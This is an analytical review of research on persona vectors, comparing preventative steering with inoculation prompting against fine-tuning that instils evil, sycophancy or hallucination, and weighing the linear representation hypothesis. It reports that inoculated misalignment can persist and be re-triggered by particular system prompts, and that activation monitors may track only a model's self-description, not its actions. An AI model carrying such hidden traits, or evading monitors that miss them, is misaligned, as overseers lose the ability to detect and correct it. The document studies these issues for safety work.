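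Neither a prompt nor the vector is consistently better at preventing a new trait. Grant and colleagues tried to match the two methods by how much harmless learning each blocked. At these settings, both gave similar protection against evil in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, but in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the evil score was 0.9 with the prompt and 55.8 with the vector.

A group of research fellows compared preventative steering with prompting in July 2026 and found more in favour of steering. They used a sycophancy task, two datasets that cause emergent misalignment, and mathematics answers in a mixture of languages. Steering generally did as well as prompting or better, and its clearest advantage was that it can be reversed. Subtracting the Spanish vector during training made a model learn more Spanish from the mixture, as one would expect if the weights compensate for the vector's effect. Prompting did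 not reverse in this way, as an instruction never to speak Spanish made the model learn less of it.

The results on emergent misalignment are much weaker. Both methods eliminated it, but plain fine-tuning had produced misaligned answers only 1.4% of the time on one dataset and 2.6% on the other. A commenter objected that the test had just eight questions, and that sampling more answers to each does not make up for having so few questions. They added that in the original work on emergent misalignment, the rate was about two-thirds lower on a new set of questions. The objection seems right, because eight questions are too few to support conclusions about differences of one or two percentage points.

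Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Adapters*, used 48 questions for emergent misalignment and compared methods across nine setups, each with one trait the model should learn and one it should not. On average, neither steering nor prompting was better at both teaching the wanted trait and preventing the unwanted one, and the confidence intervals were wide. The researchers also proposed training an adapter, a small set of extra weights, to produce the unwanted trait. They attach the adapter during fine-tuning, keep its weights fixed, and remove it afterward. Adapters had the best average trade-offs, but the confidence intervals leave the size of the advantage unclear.

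Prompting works especially poorly for traits that a prompt cannot elicit. Riché and colleagues tested a cipher the model did not know, hate speech it refused to write, and sycophancy in a base model that followed instructions poorly. Inoculation prompting was among the worst methods in these setups. Preventative steering worked for the cipher and hate speech but not for sycophancy in the base model.

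Inoculation prompts can also leave the model with the trait, which certain prompts can still trigger. For example, after training with a prompt that called the model malicious and evil, a system prompt saying that it was *not* a malicious, evil assistant could bring the misalignment back. A developer who tested only ordinary prompts would miss the misalignment.

Even when prompting suppresses a trait, the behaviour that replaces it may not be what the developer wanted. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* used greatest common divisor problems in which a model should reject a user's false answer and give the right one. Inoculation prompting rarely produced a genuine correction.

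### What else the model fails to learn

A defence that stopped a model from learning anything would also stop it from learning to be evil, so Grant and colleagues tested how selective the defences are. They put every malicious training answer in capital letters. A selective defence would block the malice but still let the model learn to write in capitals.

| Defence during training | Evil score | Letters in capitals |
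|---|---|---|
| None | 93.2 | 98.5% |
| Vector, coefficient 1 | 61.1 | 96.5% |
| Vector, coefficient 2 | 32.5 | 57.9% |
| Vector, coefficient 3 | 18.4 | 11.5% |
| Vector, coefficient 9 | 1.4 | 11.0% |
| Ten prompts, one drawn at random per example | 81.4 | 97.3% |
| Three prompts, one drawn at random per example | 32.7 | 50.1% |
| One fixed prompt | 1.8 | 2.4% |

When either method blocked most of the malice, it also blocked much of the harmless style. The near-perfect protection at strong settings is less impressive than it looks, because the model was learning little of either. The training recipe affects how selective the prompts are. With a recipe that other researchers had used, a single prompt against evil let through 39% of the capitals, though the evil score was also somewhat higher.

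Preventative steering can also fail to stop the trait it targets. When Grant and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on hallucinated answers, the hallucination vector reduced the hallucination score only from 99.3 to 86.0, even with a coefficient of 9. Before training, the vector had strongly reversed the gradient, so such a reversal does not guarantee protection. In the smaller Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a hallucination vector barely lowered the score (99.2 to 98.5), while a vector for talking like a pirate cut that trait from 95.2 to 2.5.

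Tang and colleagues had similar trouble with hallucination. At a coefficient of 3, their fine-tuned models still scored between 70% and 95%. In the new-facts experiment, by contrast, preventative steering returned hallucination to its normal level. That experiment added vectors at every layer, whereas the Tang and Grant teams added one at a single layer for these tests. Steering every layer moves the activations more at a given coefficient, which may explain part of the disagreement. But the training data also differed, and nobody has shown which difference is responsible.

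Tang and colleagues mainly questioned whether MMLU can reveal side effects on safety. As they increased the coefficient from 0 to 3, MMLU scores varied by at most 2.1 percentage points, but the models' willingness to help with harmful requests changed a great deal. With the hallucination vector, the success rate of the harmful requests in HarmBench, a standard safety test, fell from 61% to 22% in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, from 72% to 4% in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and from 91% to 6% in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Most of this drop happened at coefficients up to 1.25, where the vector had less effect on the trait it was meant to control and the models still hallucinated more than 96% of the time.

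More refusal of harmful requests is usually welcome, and here the steering may have prevented damage from the data. Without steering, the models fine-tuned on hallucinated answers complied with far more harmful requests than those fine-tuned on sycophantic ones (61% versus 8% in Llama). Preventative steering may have preserved refusals by making the models learn less from the data in general, but the experiment did not test this.

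The sycophancy vector had smaller effects, and their direction differed between safety tests. In Llama, the attack success rate on HarmBench rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe requests on XSTest fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, the HarmBench rate ended at its starting value, but compliance on XSTest rose from 42% to 59%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small changes in Llama could be noise. The 17-point rise in the larger Qwen model is less likely to be noise, and a developer who checked only MMLU and HarmBench would have missed it.

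## What the results say about the linear representation hypothesis

Monitoring, data screening and preventative steering all treat a trait as a direction, but they could work even if the model represents the trait in a more complicated way. Whether it does depends partly on what the linear representation hypothesis claims.

### What the hypothesis claims

The speaker in *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?*, a talk hosted by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the hypothesis "widely believed folk wisdom" and says researchers have used the term "linear representation" in at least three different ways.

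For character traits, the most useful definition is Chris Olah's, from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024). Olah starts from features, the things a model keeps track of, such as a topic or a tone. A representation is linear if it meets two conditions. Composition is addition, so a model represents informal feedback by adding a vector for informality to a vector for feedback. Intensity is scaling, so a stronger feature has a longer vector in the same direction. If both conditions hold for traits, an activation has the form

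h = b + x₁v₁ + x₂v₂ + …

where v₁ and v₂ are the directions of two traits, x₁ and x₂ are their intensities, and b is everything else. Adding αv₁ would raise the first trait's intensity by α and leave the second trait alone.

Neither condition requires a feature to be a single direction. Some models represent the days of the week as points on a ring, which takes two dimensions. This can still be linear by Olah's definition, as long as each day keeps the same direction at every intensity and combines with other features by addition. The three evil vectors from the pretraining study, which produced different kinds of evil, could likewise be directions within one multidimensional feature, so they are evidence against a single evil direction but not necessarily against linearity.

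The hypothesis also has a weak form, that models represent some concepts linearly, and a strong form, that they represent all concepts this way. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, credits this distinction to a 2024 essay by Smith. Persona vectors could support the weak form for the traits tested, but could never establish the strong form, which a single exception would refute.

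### Reading, steering and representing

A trait is linearly readable if projections onto some direction track it, and linearly steerable if adding a vector changes it. A trait could meet both conditions without the model representing it as that direction. For the model to represent it that way, earlier layers would have to encode the trait by adding to the activation along the direction, and later layers would have to produce the trait in response to that addition.

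Steering alone can't show that a model relies on a particular direction, because many different vectors can have the same effect. Removing the direction is a better test. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found a direction that models use when they refuse requests. Erasing it at every layer stopped most refusals, which suggests that the models needed it to refuse. Most persona-vector experiments instead add or subtract a fixed amount of the vector. Adding it tests whether it is enough to produce the trait. Subtracting it differs from removing it, because subtraction can push an activation well past the point where the trait is absent.

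### Turning one trait up

*PERSONA* applies the 2025 recipe to both ends of the "Big Five" personality dimensions that psychologists use, which gives ten traits. These are the judge's scores for six of them:

| Trait | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Inventive | 42.3 | 63.3 | 88.4 | 96.1 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Careless | 0.7 | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
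| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |
| Calm | 54.8 | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 |

Adding more of the vector generally strengthens the trait until the score nears its ceiling, as scaling predicts. But equal increases in α don't raise the score equally. The carelessness score rises by 81 points with the first unit of its vector and by 12 with the second. This isn't a serious problem for the hypothesis, because Olah's condition concerns the activation, and a judge's score on a bounded scale needn't be proportional to the activation.

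For the same reason, the paper's evidence for a linear relationship between α and trait scores is weaker than it looks. For most traits, α and the score on a personality questionnaire adapted into scenarios had a correlation above 0.9. The nervous scores in the table have a correlation of 0.95 with α, even though they rise by 6, then 33, then 51 points as α increases.

The self-interest vector barely worked. *PERSONA* attributes this to safety training, but the vector might also be a poor estimate of the trait's direction, or the trait might not have a single direction. One way to investigate is to check whether the differences between individual pairs of examples point in similar directions, since *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* finds that steering works better when they do. If those differences all have length 1 and an average cosine of c with one another,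 their mean, which is the steering vector, has a length of about √c. That length is 0.9 when c = 0.81 but only 0.2 when c = 0.04, in which case the vector describes hardly any individual example well.

Zeng and colleagues' 53 traits cover conversation, therapy, primary teaching and work as an agent. They call a trait natural if it already scores high and gains little from steering. A trait is intractable if it scores low and barely responds to steering, or if the recipe produces no usable vector. Qwen3-8B had 28 steerable traits, 24 natural and 1 intractable. gpt-oss-20b had 18 steerable, 29 natural and 5 intractable, leaving out evil, for which the standard extraction had failed.

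These counts don't measure what share of traits are linear. A natural trait can't rise enough to test scaling, and an intractable one may have a direction that the recipe missed. Even for the steerable traits, the study did not compare the vectors with random ones of the same length.

### Adding traits together

Composition is a more demanding test, because adding two vectors should produce both traits at their usual strengths. *PERSONA* reports a case where this worked almost perfectly. Steering with the inventive and nervous vectors together gave scores of 87.9 for inventive and 44.8 for nervous, compared with 88.4 and 45.6 with each vector alone. The side effects on carelessness also added up. The inventive vector raised it by 0.7 points, the nervous vector by 7.7, and the two together by 8.4.

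The two vectors were nearly perpendicular, but many of the others were not. The cosine was 0.60 between the nervous and careless vectors and 0.75 between calm and dependable. Adding twice the nervous vector raised nervousness from 13.0 to 96.8 and carelessness from 2.8 to 18.2. *PERSONA* treats the increase in carelessness as a small and predictable side effect.

The effect on carelessness is also surprisingly small. If the two vectors are about equally long, adding twice the nervous vector moves the activation 1.2 vector lengths along the careless direction (2 × 0.60). Adding the careless vector once moves it only one length, yet that raised carelessness to 83.8. A large projection onto the careless vector therefore doesn't always make a model careless, and a monitor that relied on this projection would have raised a false alarm about a model that was mainly nervous. What the vectors share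 may represent something more general than either trait.

Zeng and colleagues tested how trait vectors combine, using all 171 pairs of 19 conversational traits in Qwen3-8B. They added both vectors at layer 20, each with a coefficient of 2.5. They called a pair constructive if both traits scored at least 50 and neither scored more than 20 points lower than when steered alone. In a dominant pair, one trait stayed at 50 or above while the other lost more than 20 points. In a destructive pair, both lost more than 20.

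| Pair | Constructive | Dominant | Destructive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two natural traits | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| One natural, one steerable | 26 | 22 | 0 |
| Two steerable traits | 35 | 45 | 40 |
| All pairs | 64 | 67 | 40 |

Only pairs of steerable traits collapsed. Zeng and colleagues suggest that natural traits act as anchors, but a pair that includes a natural trait is also an easier test, because the model shows that trait even without its vector.

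In most pairs, the effects of the two vectors did not simply add, but not every failure is evidence against linear representation. The 19 traits include optimistic and sombre, and no response can score highly on both, however the model represents them. The combined steering was also much stronger than in *PERSONA*'s test, which used a coefficient of 1 for each vector. Two perpendicular vectors of equal length, each with a coefficient of 2.5, move an activation about 3.5 vector lengths, and vectors that point in similar directions move it up to 5. Repeating the experiment at lower strengths would show whether the traits interfere with each other or the activations move too far from normal.

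Steering that works in answers to short questions may also fail in other tasks. Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, extracted vectors for writing preferences from the same model families as the 2025 paper. When they applied the vectors to summaries and emails, the steering varied in effectiveness.

### Talking and acting

A trait such as forgiveness usually covers both what someone says and what they do. Sun and Zhang found that a persona vector can move the two in opposite directions. They built a forgiveness vector and had Qwen2.5-7B play games against a partner who had wronged it. In the Trust Game, one player sends money to another, the amount triples, and the recipient decides how much to return. As they added more of the vector, the judge rated the model's responses as more forgiving, but its choices became less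 forgiving. It talked about rebuilding confidence but sent a cautious sum of around $30. Its choices also became less forgiving in a game about costly punishment and another about choosing a partner.

The altruism vector changed the model's choices in the expected direction, but less than it changed the model's words. In a game where the model could compensate someone it had harmed, a steering coefficient of 5 tripled the altruism rating but raised the payment by only half.

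Sun and Zhang also suggest that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one axis. That would explain why gifts grew again under strong subtraction, and why prompts that encouraged selfishness left the projection almost the same as with no prompt. They consider that the model may have been selfish by default, but this would not explain why gifts grew again.

*Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) more systematically separated what models say from what they choose. The researchers built risk-taking vectors in nine ways for four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Five methods, including the persona-vector method, used descriptions of a kind of person. Two used instructions for a particular task, such as turning over as many cards as possible. The other two used no descriptions and compared the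 model's activations when it was inclined to take more risk with its activations when it was inclined to take less.

The researchers then measured the model's behaviour in two tasks. In one, it decided how many cards to turn over when some carried a penalty. In the other, it decided how many times to pump up a balloon that might burst. The model also filled in a general personality questionnaire and one about its willingness to take risks. The researchers counted an effect only if it was more than 3.5 standard deviations from the average effect of random directions.

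Vectors built from descriptions passed this threshold in 31 of 40 tests on questionnaires and in none of 40 on choices. The pattern held at strengths up to eight times the main setting. Vectors built from the model's own choices passed in all 16 tests on choices but had weak, inconsistent effects on the questionnaires. Task instructions affected both, but their effect on choices came mostly from cues about quantity. Removing the directions for these cues from the vectors left only 32% of the effect on choices.

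The vectors that changed a model's choices were nearly perpendicular to those that changed its self-description. Adding one of each kind could make a model describe itself as more of a risk-taker and take more risks. Reversing the sign of the self-description vector made self-description and choices shift in opposite directions 69% to 89% of the time, depending on the model.

For risk-taking, then, the persona-vector method finds a direction for how a model describes itself. The vectors built from choices don't represent general risk-taking either, since they kept only 7% of their effect when the researchers applied them to the other task. Risk-taking may be an unusually hard case, because in people, too, questionnaires about risk agree with one another, but behavioural tasks correlate weakly with them and with each other. The experiment also used single decisions, which the researchers measured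 from the probabilities the model gave to possible answers. Still, the result weakens the case for inferring a disposition from a judge's score, and most evidence for persona vectors consists of such scores.

### How many dimensions personas need

If each trait had its own independent direction, a collection of hundreds of traits would spread across hundreds of dimensions. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the main dimensions along which personas differ. They had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a ghost and a bard, and computed an average activation for each role. They then used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions that account for the most variation.

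Between 4 and 19 directions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. The main one measured how close a role was to the model's default assistant character. The researchers also needed few directions to describe the variation among 240 traits, and the main one ran from traits such as calm and methodical to flippant and bitter.

Hundreds of trait vectors in so few dimensions must overlap heavily. This could explain why *PERSONA*'s calm vector was so similar to its dependable vector, and its nervous vector to its careless one. The first two may partly encode closeness to the assistant character, and the other two distance from it. A persona vector would then combine a general shift toward or away from that character with something specific to the trait.

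The study shows how much personas overlap, but not that models represent them linearly. Principal component analysis describes any set of points using straight directions, even if the points lie on a curve. The 30% of the variation that the components don't capture could also matter a great deal for behaviour.

### One vector with four effects

Hewitt challenges both of Olah's conditions. In one experiment, he trained a single vector v to steer a language model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One task was to write text with a negative tone. Adding α₁v steered the model towards the first task alone, α₂v towards the second alone, and so on. If a vector's length represented intensity, a longer vector would produce more of the same effect.

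In the other experiment, he trained two vectors that each steered the model towards a different task but whose sum steered it towards an unrelated third task. If behaviors composed by vector addition, the sum would produce both original effects.

Such vectors can exist because the approximation αJv, under which steering effects scale and add, holds only for small pushes. Larger pushes change the later layers' sensitivities, so those layers can respond one way when the projection onto v is between 2 and 3 and an entirely different way when it is between 5 and 6.

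An obvious objection is that these vectors are unnatural. Hewitt found them by gradient descent, adjusting their entries until they had the effects he wanted. With thousands of entries to adjust, it may not be surprising that some vector has four effects. A difference of means, by contrast, comes from activations the model produces when it shows a trait.

Hewitt replies that he sees no reason to call a difference of means more natural than a trained vector, since averages in spaces with thousands of dimensions are odd too, and trained vectors steer better while preserving the quality of the text. He invites anyone who relies on naturalness to define it in a way that excludes his examples, and accepts that such a definition may exist. He also concedes that some directions may be truly linear, but he disputes the assumption that linearity is dependable enough for interpretability and safety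 work to rely on.

The reply is only partly convincing. How well a vector steers has little bearing on whether the model uses it as a feature. Also, gradient descent optimizes Hewitt's vectors for a chosen effect on the output, while a persona vector is a difference of means, fixed before anyone steers with it except for the choice of layer. The predictions that a persona vector would steer as expected and that fine-tuning on bad data would move activations along it could therefore have failed. Hewitt's vectors yield no comparable predictions about what the model does without steering.

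But his experiments do show that we can't conclude a vector represents a trait just because adding it produces the trait. His single vector steers towards four tasks, and it would be strange to conclude that the model represents all four as one direction. Differences of means also don't always scale well, since the altruism vector's effect reverses when a large multiple of it is subtracted.

### What this leaves of the persona-vector claim

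For many traits, there is a direction along which moderate steering makes a judge see more of the trait in the model's text, and some of these directions combine well when added. These results support something close to the weak form of the linear representation hypothesis, within a limited range of steering strengths and contexts.

The evidence that models represent each trait as one direction is much weaker. Vectors extracted from different texts differ even for the same trait, a direction's meaning can change during a conversation, and a model's words and its choices can have separate directions. Grant and colleagues' models still became evil when the researchers removed the gradient's component along the evil vector, so training could produce the trait without pushing activations in that direction.

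Preventative steering doesn't depend on the stronger claim, because developers can measure whether the trained model behaves better. Monitoring depends on it more, because someone who watches a projection instead of the behaviour has to trust that the direction still tracks the trait. A vector built from descriptions may track only how the model writes, so a developer would need to test it against the actions of any agent that spends money or edits files, probably separately for each kind of task.
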